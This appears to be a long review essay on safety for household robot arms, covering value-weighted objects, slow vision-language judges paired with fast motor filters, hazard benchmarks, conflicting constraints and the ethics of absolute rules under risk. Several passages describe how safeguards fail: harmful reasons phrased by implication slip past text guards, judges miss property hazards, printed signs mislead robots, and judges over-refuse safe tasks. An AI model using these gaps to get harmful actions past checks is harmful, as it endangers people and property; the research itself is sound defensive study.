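Suppose the person brings a cup within 20 centimetres of a laptop 5% of the time, and within 20 centimetres of a cereal box 50% of the time. If the language model's ratings give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, multiplying them by these frequencies gives scores of 0.015 for the laptop and 0.45 for the cereal box. An advantage of this method is that the data can be collected without spilling any water. But Chen and colleagues say that the absolute values have no physical meaning and only their order matters. The scores also belong to types of object, so the laptop that holds the thesis scores the same as any other that looks like it.

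*Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) likewise gives objects different risk weights and spreads each weight into the space around the object, where the arm will actually move. Kumar, Liu and Sung (2026), in *CaSCo*, use the numbers to decide what a robot may bump into. Each movable object has a risk *r*, and a physics simulator predicts which objects a movement would disturb, including those hit by other objects. The planner looks for the path with the lowest total

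*J* = Σ *r*

over every object disturbed. If a mug has a risk of 2 and the laptop 10, nudging the mug into empty space costs 2, while nudging it into the laptop costs 12. None of the filters described above represents this kind of knock-on damage.

Disturbing six mugs adds 12 to the sum, more than disturbing the laptop does, so the planner would disturb the laptop to spare the mugs, even if the owner would disagree. Each object's risk also counts only once. After the arm has brushed against the laptop, touching it again adds nothing to the sum, even if the second touch pushes it off the counter. And because the sum is a penalty rather than a constraint, it doesn't rule out any action.

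Using a single scale also means comparing harm to people with damage to things. In *GuardianBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice household dangers, raters score severity from 1 to 5. Level 3 includes both broken dishes and a minor cut, and level 4 includes both severe injury and costly damage to critical equipment. This is harmless in a test of hazard recognition, but a controller that minimised such a score would treat a badly injured person and a wrecked machine as equally serious. Limits that protect people should therefore be kept separate from any value assigned to property.

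### Learning from people which objects matter

Robots have made more progress in learning ownership than any other kind of value. In Huber, Hammele and Pirk's *COOL* (2026), a four-legged robot wanders around an office and records who handles what. Drinking from a mug counts as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it, and repeated use counts for more than a single use. When somebody asks for "Simba's backpack", a language model uses the record to classify the object as owned by a particular person, shared or unknown.

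The system answered 84% of 30 ownership questions correctly after processing three hours of a television sitcom. When the researchers swapped half the identities, accuracy fell to 50%. In the office, the robot found the right object in at least nine of ten runs on each ownership task. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that borrowed objects cause uncertainty. For example, a guest who uses a laptop all weekend could leave more evidence of ownership than an owner who is away.

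*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that asks its user questions. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. Software lists facts that would change how the robot could help, removes those it already has, and scores the rest from 0 to 2 for relevance to the current activity and from 0 to 2 for usefulness. It multiplies the two scores, and the robot asks about the fact with the highest result. For example, it might ask someone drinking from a cup, "What do you usually drink from this cup?"

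Eighteen people tried this approach and two alternatives while tidying, and 11 liked it best. The study did not check whether the stored facts were accurate. The scoring also leaves a gap in protection, because a fact unconnected to the current activity scores zero. The robot might therefore never ask about a manuscript that has lain untouched on a shelf for ten years.

Still, the way Hu and colleagues store the answers is a good model. Each record includes whom the fact concerns, when it applies, its source and its date, and a later correction replaces it. Those details matter because people in one home can want different things. *RobotValues* (2026) collects 8,707 household decisions in which values conflict, including one where a robot is clearing a storage area while the owner looks through personal belongings. One person may see a box as clutter while another sees it as a keepsake, so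 a record with a single entry for "value" would leave out someone's view.

### A fuller record of each object

Putting these pieces together, a useful record for the kitchen laptop might look like this.

| Entry | Example | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | This laptop, not the spare | The rules follow the object when somebody moves it |
| Vulnerabilities | Water, heat, falls | Which held objects must stay away |
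| Owner and permissions | The student; housemates may move it but not lend it | Who can approve an exception |
| Replacement | $1,200, but no other copy of the thesis | The size of the safety margin |
| Dependence | The student needs it on Thursday morning | Where the robot may leave it, and when |
| Sentiment | None mentioned | Whether the robot may touch it at all |
| Status | In use | Whether to protect it |
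| Source and date | The student, on Tuesday | When to ask again |

Most of this belongs in the planner, and the filter can receive an object's value as a required clearance. Suppose the chance that spilled water reaches the laptop halves with every 5 centimetres of extra clearance. To keep the expected loss the same, an object worth twice as much needs 5 centimetres more, and one worth ten times as much needs about 17 centimetres more. Under that assumption, a rough estimate of value would be enough, because an error by a factor of two changes the clearance by only 5 centimetres.

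The method fails for things that people refuse to price. No finite margin corresponds to an infinite loss, and a very large one would keep the robot away from the whole counter. For a keepsake, a plain rule such as "never carry liquids in this cabinet" would probably work better than a number.

The record is also a security risk because it amounts to a list of the most precious things in a home, with their locations and the best ways to damage them. Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment showed how little an attacker would need to change to turn such information against the owner. Huber and colleagues call for consent, access controls and limits on how long a robot keeps its observations. If the record stays in the planner, an attacker who breaks into only the filter will find just the shapes to avoid.

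## Judging harm from context fast enough to act on it

If a power strip lies where a glass usually stands, the kitchen arm can pour water onto it with the same joint angles, speeds and torques it would use to fill the glass. The lowest layer therefore cannot distinguish the two actions. A constraint can stop the arm in time only if another program correctly judges, before the cup tips, that water and a power strip are dangerous together.

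### The same motion in safe and unsafe scenes

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests robots on pairs of scenes like these. Each of its 51 risky tasks has safe twins that need the same skill but involve a different object or target. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a stovetop in the risky one. The hazards fall into seven categories, including fire, electricity, privacy and damage to belongings.

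In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models on demonstrations of only the safe tasks from ten of these pairs. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. On a real Franka arm, the model π₀ completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of unsafe ones. When a soft mannequin stood in for a baby, the arm completed the safe handover in 89% of trials and the unsafe one in 82%.

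A robot may fail at an unsafe task because it is clumsy rather than cautious, so Chen and colleagues also recorded whether each run reached the point where harm was imminent. In simulation, π₀ completed 33% of the unsafe tasks but reached that point in 61% of runs. In the 28% of runs that make up the difference, the robot may have failed only because an object slipped, yet counting only completed tasks would have classed those runs as safe.

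Chen and colleagues generated demonstrations of refusal, in which the robot approaches the hazard and then turns back, and trained on an equal mix of these and the safe demonstrations. Unsafe completions on the real arm fell sharply, to 0.4%, while safe completions stayed about the same, at 47.4%. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs that look and sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby.

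### A slow judge and a fast filter

Engineers can add a model, separate from the action model, that judges which actions the scene makes dangerous. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys such defences and describes a common design with two loops. In the slow loop, which runs about once a second, a vision-language model monitors the scene and a language model translates instructions into formal rules that define the safe set. The fast loop is a safety filter that runs about 100 times a second and keeps the arm inside that set.

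Li and colleagues call the fast loop "semantically blind", because it works with positions and distances and has no information about what the objects are. In their example, the slow loop turns "stay away from the laptop" into

**G**(‖*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ‖ > *d*)

Here *p*ₕ is the position of the hand, *p*ₗ is the position of the laptop, *d* is the minimum distance, and **G** means "at every moment".

Either the positions in this rule or the rule itself can go out of date. If somebody slides the laptop along the counter, tracking software can update *p*ₗ many times a second, and the rule still works. But if somebody puts down a power strip, no rule covers it, and the fast loop will let the arm pour water there until the slow loop has judged the new scene. Running the filter at 1,000 cycles a second instead of 100 would not shorten that wait.

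Li and colleagues note that repeated corrections by the filter can push the robot into situations unlike any in its training data, where it performs worse. A cautious filter also blocks some harmless actions, a problem they call over-refusal.

### What can change in a second

Suppose the judge takes an image, spends one second analysing it, and then takes the next. The person starts reaching for the salt just after the judge takes an image. Their hand moves at 1 metre per second, while the arm carries the cup at 0.5 metres per second.

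| Time | Person | Judge | Motor loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Standing back from the counter | Takes the first image | Enforces the current rule |
| 0.05 s | Starts to reach | Is analysing the first image | Enforces the same rule |
| 1 s | Has reached almost a metre across the counter | Finds no person in the first image and takes a second | Has run 1,000 cycles |
| 2 s | Is holding the salt in the arm's path | Finds the person and issues a new rule | Has run 2,000 cycles and moved the cup 1 metre |

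The motor loop enforced its rule correctly in all 2,000 cycles, but the rule was for a kitchen with nobody at the counter.

Some judges check the scene less often than this. The one in *HazardArena* checks at the start of a task and then about every 20 steps, which would be every two seconds for a robot that takes ten steps a second. In *VoLo* (2026), a robot system in which a vision-language model supervises other tools, the monitor runs once every five seconds. The arm's own actions can also make a judgement out of date. Feng and colleagues point out in their survey of robot safety that a single action may immediately change the risks in a scene. If the arm lifts a newspaper and uncovers the laptop, the last judgement no longer applies.

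A wider margin around people would rarely solve the problem. During a two-second delay, the person's hand and the cup could close a gap of 3 metres, which is more clearance than most kitchens allow. Slowing the arm to 0.1 metres per second would limit its own movement during the delay to 20 centimetres, but probably make it too slow for most kitchen work.

A better solution for the reaching hand is for the arm to stop whenever a fast sensor detects a new shape nearby, and wait for the judge to identify it. The sensor does not need to distinguish a hand from a tea towel, though this means the arm will stop for both. Stopping this way does not work for hazards that add no new shape, such as a stove that somebody has just switched on.

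Li and colleagues also describe a faster monitor, which learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and objects normally move and raises an alarm within a tenth of a second when they deviate. It can detect a slipping cup, but it may miss an arm pouring smoothly onto a power strip, because it only detects unusual motion.

### How often the judge is wrong

Chen and colleagues tested two vision-language models as judges, giving them the instruction, an image of the scene, or both.

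| Judge | Input | Unsafe scenes caught | Safe scenes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image and text | 86.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text only | 100% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image only | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and text | 83.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text only | 91.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image only | 24.2% | 12.6% |

With both inputs, the larger and newer model, Qwen3-VL-32B, caught slightly fewer hazards but also refused slightly fewer safe tasks, so it was not clearly better at telling safe scenes from unsafe ones. Given only images, the smaller model labeled every scene unsafe, so its perfect score for catching hazards is not evidence that it can recognize them.

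False alarms would matter more in a home than in the test, because most household tasks are safe. If 10 of every 1,000 tasks were dangerous, the smaller judge, with both inputs, would catch about 9 of them but would also refuse about 149 of the 990 safe tasks. Only about 1 refusal in 18 would be justified, and many owners would probably start overriding the refusals.

The errors also varied by type of hazard. With both inputs, the larger model caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, although it refused a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. It caught none of the property hazards, in which belongings are damaged or lost. These include throwing away a wallet or a ring, which most people would recognise as a mistake. A judge like this would probably stop the arm from pouring water onto the power strip but let it put the owner's manuscript in the bin.

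### Harm that is only implied

Sometimes the danger comes from why somebody wants a task done, not from the scene. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, took five ordinary kitchen tasks in simulation, such as turning on a stove, and attached harmful reasons to them. They worded each reason three ways: one only implied the harm, one stated it as a fact, and one announced it bluntly. They used a harmless reason of similar length as a control.

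The robot model π₀.₅ completed 97.1% of tasks when the stated reason was harmless and between 95% and 97% when it was harmful, whatever the wording. A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed no tasks with either kind of reason because it could not handle the extra sentence, so its failures on harmful requests don't show caution.

Karne and Balaji then tested three text guards, programs that screen instructions before the robot receives them. The guards flagged 92% to 98% of the blunt requests but at most 6% of those that only implied the harm. People who read a sample of the instructions recognised the harm in 82% of the implied cases, so the instructions did contain clues to it. These readers also labelled 10% of the harmless controls as harmful. With one guard, the robot completed the task without triggering an alarm in 95% of the implied-harm runs.

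Making the guards more sensitive stopped more of the implied-harm runs but also flagged more harmless instructions. Karne and Balaji found that to stop more than half of those runs, most guards had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions. They suggest that the guards fail because their developers built them for chat, where people making harmful requests usually state their goal. With a robot, the harm often depends on who will be affected. The study covers one simulated kitchen and 51 reasons, so the exact rates may differ in other settings.

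The researchers also used a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless instructions based on the models' internal activations. It worked almost perfectly on PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π₀.₅ was built from. After robot training, the classifier's score for implied harm fell from 0.99 to about 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Robot training may make harm harder to detect from inside the model, although the information could remain in a form that a simple classifier misses.

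### From the instruction to the motion

Even when a model correctly identifies what an instruction refers to, the robot may not move accordingly. In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) kept the camera image and the robot's position the same and changed only the instruction, for example from "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin". They then checked whether the robot's next movement changed more than it normally does when an instruction is only reworded.

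A separate vision-language model identified the new target in 100% of cases when the instruction named it, and in 95.8% when the instruction described its position relative to another object. Jin and colleagues counted a robot model's movement as changed if the difference exceeded a threshold, which they set so that 5% of simple rewordings would exceed it. OpenVLA's movement changed in only 6.8% and 7.7% of the cases with a new target, barely more often than for a rewording. Another model, Octo, did much better, at 42.7% and 37.5%.

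OpenVLA also kept making nearly the same movement after 92.7% of invalid instructions, such as blank or impossible ones. Jin and colleagues added a check that extracts the target and the forbidden actions from the instruction and blocks the movement if the instruction is invalid. This reduced the rate to 2.8%, while 94.0% of normal instructions still got through. On a harder set with less predictable wording, the check blocked 78.0% of invalid instructions. Asking the vision-language model directly whether to proceed blocked 87.0% of these. Combining the two blocked all of them but reduced the share of normal instructions let through to 92.2%.

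These results support enforcing a judge's verdict outside the action model. If the judge only adds "do not pour water on the power strip" to the instruction, the arm may pour anyway. A filter that receives the power strip as a forbidden region, or a gate that stops the motors, does not depend on the action model following that instruction. However, Jin and colleagues tested mostly single movements and short sequences, and their check does not detect collisions or bad grasps.

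### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmarks

A judge also needs a standard to apply. Google DeepMind has worked on robot constitutions, which are written rules that a model consults when deciding whether an action is acceptable. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., first released March 2025) describes a way to generate these rules automatically from real-world data. It also introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, which contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions based on images of real scenes and hospital injury reports.

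A constitution is written in ordinary language, so something has to interpret it for each scene, which puts it in the slow loop. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's ethical substrate would have the same difficulty, since it also has to work out what an action means before approving it.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits. The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They were worse at judging whether an action would make things safer; the best model scored 74%. Accuracy was lower on videos than on text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5.

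The images tested whether a model could apply a stated limit to what it saw. A typical limit was that the robot could not lift more than 20 kilograms, or that its simple clamp could not hold objects that would swing out of its grip. The model had to point to objects the robot could safely lift, or to a safe place to grasp one. Even the best model broke the limits in more than a third of cases.

Jindal and colleagues also asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented each injury in the videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of them. A warning half a second late can be useless, since an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 25 centimetres in that time.

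Google DeepMind introduced another successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It tests how well a model supervises a robot as well as how well it recognises danger. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model has to refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop when a person comes too close or the hardware fails, keep the action model from attempting tasks it probably cannot do, and ask for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

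Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google DeepMind's new planning model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. It stopped a humanoid when a person was near and let it resume only after the area was clear. In a separate test of finding the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was 91.3% accurate, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds, or almost a quarter of a cup if the cup takes four seconds to fill.

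Models from other companies are improving too. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six models, one of them Google's, control of robots and found that GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher on ordinary tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the safety test, Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object, though refusing most of the time is still a weak standard for such a blatant request.

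Good benchmark results also don't account for a robot's particular surroundings. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark necessary but insufficient, because the benchmark tests a model's behaviour without certifying the whole system or determining what a given robot may do at a given site.

### Better models and guarantees

Some of this evidence suggests that better models will close the gap. If so, each generation of judges should catch more hazards, refuse fewer safe tasks and answer sooner. Robots should also complete fewer unsafe tasks as they get better at safe ones. The results for Gemini Robotics ER 2 fit this prediction, and so does the fall from 39.6% to 0.4% after refusal training. But the models trained only on safe tasks completed more unsafe ones as they improved, so developers have to train for safety as well as skill.

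Improving accuracy can also reduce speed. Jindal and colleagues found that all the models they tested became safer when they had more time to reason, and that smaller, faster models generally did worse. More reasoning lengthens the slow loop unless faster hardware makes up the time. Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 finds key moments about as accurately as much larger models and runs four times as fast, which suggests that developers can increase speed without losing much accuracy.

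The opposing argument is that a guarantee cannot be stronger than the judgement it depends on, so failures will remain however good the filter becomes. If a judge catches 86.7% of unsafe scenes, a perfect filter will still let through 133 of every 1,000. The argument also implies that the misses will cluster, as they did with property hazards and implied harm, so a judge with a high average could still give no protection in one category. People could exploit these gaps. Li and colleagues describe research in which people misled a robot with signs or printed text in its workspace, without access to its software.

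Testing can make such failures less likely but cannot rule them out. After refusal training, π₀ completed none of the 100 unsafe handovers to the mannequin. If the trials were independent, that result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to scenes like those they tested.

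The two positions concern different questions. Better models may well make household robots safe enough for most owners, who care how often accidents happen. But the original proposal was for a rule that no higher program could override, and the judge is a higher program. It can override the rule by classifying the power strip as harmless, without changing the filter's code.

Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. If the judge misses 13.3% of hazards and a second, independent check misses 10%, about 1.3% get past both. A filter that takes its forbidden regions from the judge isn't independent, because it misses the same hazards. Limits on speed and force apply whatever the judge decides, but they would not keep the water off the power strip.

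## When every option harms someone or carries some risk

Even if the judge recognised every hazard in time, there might still be no command that obeys all the filter's rules, for example when the cup is between the laptop and a reaching hand. Suppose the cup is 0.1 metres from the no-go zone over the laptop and 0.1 metres from the hand on the other side, which is approaching at 0.5 metres per second. With *α* = 2 per second, the barrier condition requires the cup to move away from the hand, toward the laptop, at 0.3 metres per second or faster, but lets it approach the laptop at no more than 0.2 metres per second.

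### Choosing which rule to break

Engineers can make the arm stop, they can rank the rules, or they can let the arm break a rule with a penalty. The table shows what each choice would do if the cup can move only along the line between the hand and the laptop, and the hand keeps approaching.

| Fallback | Cup's initial speed away from the hand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 m/s | The hand hits the cup after 0.2 seconds |
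| Put the person first | 0.3 m/s | The cup enters the laptop's zone after about 0.29 seconds |
| Put the laptop first | 0.2 m/s | The hand hits the cup after about 0.29 seconds |
| Relax both rules equally | 0.25 m/s | Both happen after 0.4 seconds |

The hand and the zone are 0.2 metres apart, and the gap closes in 0.4 seconds. The fallback can only determine which rule the robot relaxes, and when.

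Stopping is the obvious choice because it works whenever the robot is the only thing moving. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) notes that in its model, a command of zero meets every constraint as long as the robots are in the safe set. It contrasts this with an earlier system that had to keep a moving evader in view, where the software sometimes had to relax a constraint to find a command. The person reaching for the salt creates the same difficulty because they are moving too.

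To relax a constraint, engineers usually add a slack variable, *δ*, which is the amount by which the command may miss the requirement:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh* − *δ*

The software then adds a penalty for *δ* to whatever it is minimising. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a penalty proportional to *δ*², and a smaller penalty allows larger violations. In the kitchen, the two rules conflict by 0.1 metres per second. If the penalties are squared and the person's rule has nine times the weight of the laptop's, the arm retreats at 0.29 metres per second, which still breaks the person's rule by 0.01 metres per second. No finite weight removes that violation. If the penalties are instead proportional to *δ*, giving the person's rule any more weight than the laptop's shifts the whole violation to the laptop's rule.

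Slack variables guarantee that the software will find a command, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that the command may be unsafe.

Rousseas, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers*, warn that a controller with relaxed constraints may break many of them slightly when it could have obeyed most of them fully. They propose dropping some constraints completely and enforcing the rest. Finding the largest set of constraints that a controller can obey together is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so engineers usually approximate it. The largest set is also not always the best, because a controller that only counted constraints would drop one that protects a person to keep two that protect mugs.

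Rousseas and colleagues let the controller drop only "soft" constraints and assume that some command always satisfies all the "hard" ones. That assumption fails in the kitchen if the engineer makes both rules hard. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) describes a controller for humanoids working among many obstacles, where such conflicts will occur. The controller looks for the command that violates the constraints least.

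Sometimes the conflict arises because a rule is stricter than it needs to be to prevent harm. By the earlier calculation from the pain tests, an arm with a reflected mass of 4 kilograms can hit a hand that is free to recoil at up to 1.4 metres per second without causing pain. If the kitchen arm stops, the person's hand bumps into it at 0.5 metres per second, well below that limit. An engineer could therefore let the arm fall back from "keep your distance" to "keep any contact gentle", and the cup would stay clear of the laptop. The bump might still spill the water, so this would be a bad fallback if the cup held hot tea.

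### When stopping does harm

Stopping can be the most harmful option, as when a robot arm has trapped someone's hand against a counter. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a highway where the limit is 65 miles per hour but most people drive at 80. A self-driving car there may raise the risk of an accident whether it obeys the limit or keeps up with traffic.

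"Stop" is an ambiguous instruction for a robot arm. The motors have to keep pushing against gravity to hold the arm still. If the software cuts their power while someone's hand is trapped under the arm, the arm may sag onto the hand. Brakes can prevent that, but they also keep the hand trapped. An engineer has to choose whether the arm should hold position, lock its brakes, go limp or back away, and each is right in some situations.

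The lowest layer has some of the information needed for this choice. A steady outside force on an arm that isn't moving suggests something is trapped, and the arm could back away whenever the force lasts more than half a second. But the readings at the joints would be the same if the arm were pressing on dough.

### Doing harm and allowing it

A robot that does nothing may also let a person come to harm that it could have prevented. Asimov's First Law forbids this as well as direct injury.

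Philosophers distinguish doing harm, such as pushing a child into a pond, from allowing it, such as walking past a drowning child. A common view is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equally serious harm. On this view, a doctor may leave one patient to die to reach five others, but may not kill one patient to save five. People who judge actions only by their results reject the distinction, because the number of deaths is the same in both cases. Asimov's law forbids both doing and allowing harm without ranking them, so it doesn't settle what a robot should do when it can protect one person only by hurting another.

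A filter near the motors can enforce a rule against doing harm by blocking commands, but a duty to prevent harm requires the robot to notice a danger it did not create and start an action that nobody requested. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues criticize earlier ethical layers because they could only veto what the rest of the robot proposed. They added a planner to the ethical layer so that it could propose actions itself, and used formal verification to check that the layer's decisions followed Asimov's laws. The check covers the robot's choices given its beliefs about the world, but those beliefs may be false.

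Whether an action counts as causing harm or failing to prevent it can depend on which action is treated as the default. If a robot arm is propping up a jug with its elbow and moves away, it has caused the jug to fall if the default is to stay still, but has only failed to save it if the default is to carry on working.

In 1994, Weld and Etzioni considered a duty to prevent harm. They called an agent vigilant if it stops people from harming themselves, and noted that computers already did this in a small way by asking users whether they really wanted to delete all their files. A dont-disturb rule forbids the agent to make a listed condition false, and they suggested adding a name to each rule to specify whom it applies to. A rule with the name "self" would restrict only the agent. If the name were "Sam", the agent would also try to stop Sam from breaking the rule, and if it were "everyone",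 the agent would enforce the rule on the whole household.

They saw three problems with this. First, the agent has no information about what other people are trying to do or when they have finished. A vigilant kitchen arm might put the flour away while someone was still baking. Second, they expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. Few cooks would tolerate an arm that blocked their hand whenever they reached near a hot pan. Third, an agent with incomplete information could spend all its time looking for dangers it might prevent. The arm might never fetch the water because it kept checking whether anyone had left the stove on.

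### Robots that keep others from falling into a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a simple robot with a duty to prevent harm. They started with a scenario in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and scored the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
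| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right and collide with the person | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous to the person. In this example, it turns right and causes a minor collision with the person to keep them from falling. Winfield's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015) reports that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper classified this as consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. An absolute ban on hitting people, enforced near the motors, would have prevented the rescue.

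Winfield and colleagues ran the experiment with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot was the rescuer, and a second played a person and drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect. Every half second, software simulated about 30 possible actions for the rescuer, each 10 seconds into the future. If the simulation showed the "person" falling in, the rescuer left its route and drove into the other robot's path, which triggered that robot's collision avoidance and turned it away. The rescuer succeeded in every run, though they do not report how many runs there were.

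In *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield reports 33 runs in which a rescuer robot tried to keep two other robots, standing in for people, from falling into a hole. Both were the same distance from the hole. The rescuer saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14. It had enough time to save at least one, but sometimes it set off towards one, detected the danger to the other, and turned back, losing so much time that it reached neither.

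The group deliberately left out a rule for choosing which of the two robots to rescue, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. But picking one at random and sticking with that choice would probably have saved at least one robot in nearly every run, without any judgement about which deserved rescue more.

The conditions were also easier than in a kitchen. An outside camera system tracked the robots, the rescuer received the hole's position in advance, and it assumed the "person" would keep moving in a straight line.

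People are harder to predict, and a robot that wrongly judges someone to be in danger can get in their way. In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot and a person on a grid with patches of lava. The robot had no information about where the person was going, so it judged danger from the direction they faced and how close they were to the lava. In one test, the person's route passed near the lava without crossing it, but the robot still tried to stop them. This did not break the First Law, because blocking someone's way did not count as injury.

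Alvarez and colleagues programmed a robot to choose between two people in danger. It went first to the one closer to the lava. If both were equally close, it went to whoever came last in the program's list. This rule avoids dithering, but the order of a list is a strange way to decide whom to save, and the programmer may not have thought of it as a decision.

### Small risks that add up

In the cases so far, the robot could predict what each action would do. Usually it can only estimate the chance of harm, which is a problem for any absolute rule. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways to apply such a rule to an action with probability *p* of breaking it.

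The rule could forbid the action whenever *p* is above zero. Every movement of the kitchen arm carries some risk, if only because a bearing might fail, so the arm could never move. It might not be allowed to stand still either, since someone could walk into it. Alternatively, the rule could forbid the action only when *p* is exactly 1. Hardly anything is certain, so the rule would almost never apply. The remaining possibility is to forbid the action when *p* is above some threshold, such as one in a million.

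With a threshold, actions that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. If the arm makes 2,000 motions a day, it makes 730,000 a year. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, the chance of at least one injury in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁷³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.52

To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the risk of each motion would have to be less than about 1 in 73 million.

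The result also depends on what counts as one action. If the control loop runs 1,000 times a second, a two-second motion consists of 2,000 motor commands. If the filter allowed a one-in-a-million risk for each command, the risk for the whole motion could reach 0.2%. A limit per hour or per year avoids this, but an arm that used up its yearly allowance by October would have to stop until January, even though its next motion was no more dangerous than the ones before.

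Huemer finds the same problem in criminal courts. If a court convicts people on anything less than certainty, it will almost inevitably punish an innocent person in the long run. An absolute rule against punishing the innocent would therefore seem to forbid criminal courts. Likewise, a company that sold 100,000 robotic kitchen arms, each with a 1% chance of injuring someone in a year, should expect injuries in about 1,000 homes that year.

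### Absolute rules under uncertainty

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) presents the best-known version of this argument. Two skiers are going down a mountain by different routes, and each is about to start an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who endangers it. In this example, killing a deliberate attacker is right and killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden, but nobody can tell whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

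Suppose a rule forbids shooting when the chance of killing an innocent person exceeds 10%, and each of two skiers has a 9% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shooting considered on its own. But if the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one skier is innocent is about 17%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

Some defenders of thresholds reply that the rule protects each person separately. Neither skier faces more than a 9% risk of being shot while innocent, so the danger to one doesn't strengthen the other's complaint. This reply could help the company with 100,000 customers, since each customer faces only the risk from one arm, but it doesn't help in a single kitchen, where all 730,000 motions may endanger the same person.

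In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to use stochastic dominance to derive the threshold rather than pick one. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. He assumes that fulfilling an absolute duty is better than any convenience, and that breaking one is worse than any inconvenience. In his example, someone may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a football game. If the chance that they promised is 50% or more, painting dominates going to the game. Below 50%, it does not, because going to the game is then more likely to turn out at least as well as a pleasant afternoon with no broken promise.

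A 50% threshold is far too lax for a robot. Tarsney concedes that it also seems too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person. He presents it as a minimum that other principles could raise.

Tarsney also argues that an absolute rule should apply to each choice separately, so the combined risk of shooting both skiers doesn't matter. If the only possible shot would hit both skiers, there is just one choice, and the rule forbids it. He accepts this as a drawback of his view. On his account, each of the kitchen arm's 730,000 motions would be acceptable. But the manufacturer's decision to sell the arm is a single choice with a 52% chance of an injury in the first year, which exceeds even Tarsney's threshold.

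Another way to make a rule absolute is to give violations an infinite penalty. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, shows why this fails. Suppose three medicines cure a fatal disease, but they carry a 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million chance of a fatal reaction. Multiplying an infinite penalty by any of these probabilities gives infinity, so all three medicines are rated equally bad, although a doctor should clearly choose the third. A controller that gave injury an infinite penalty would rate moving slowly and moving at full speed as equally bad if both carried any risk of injury.

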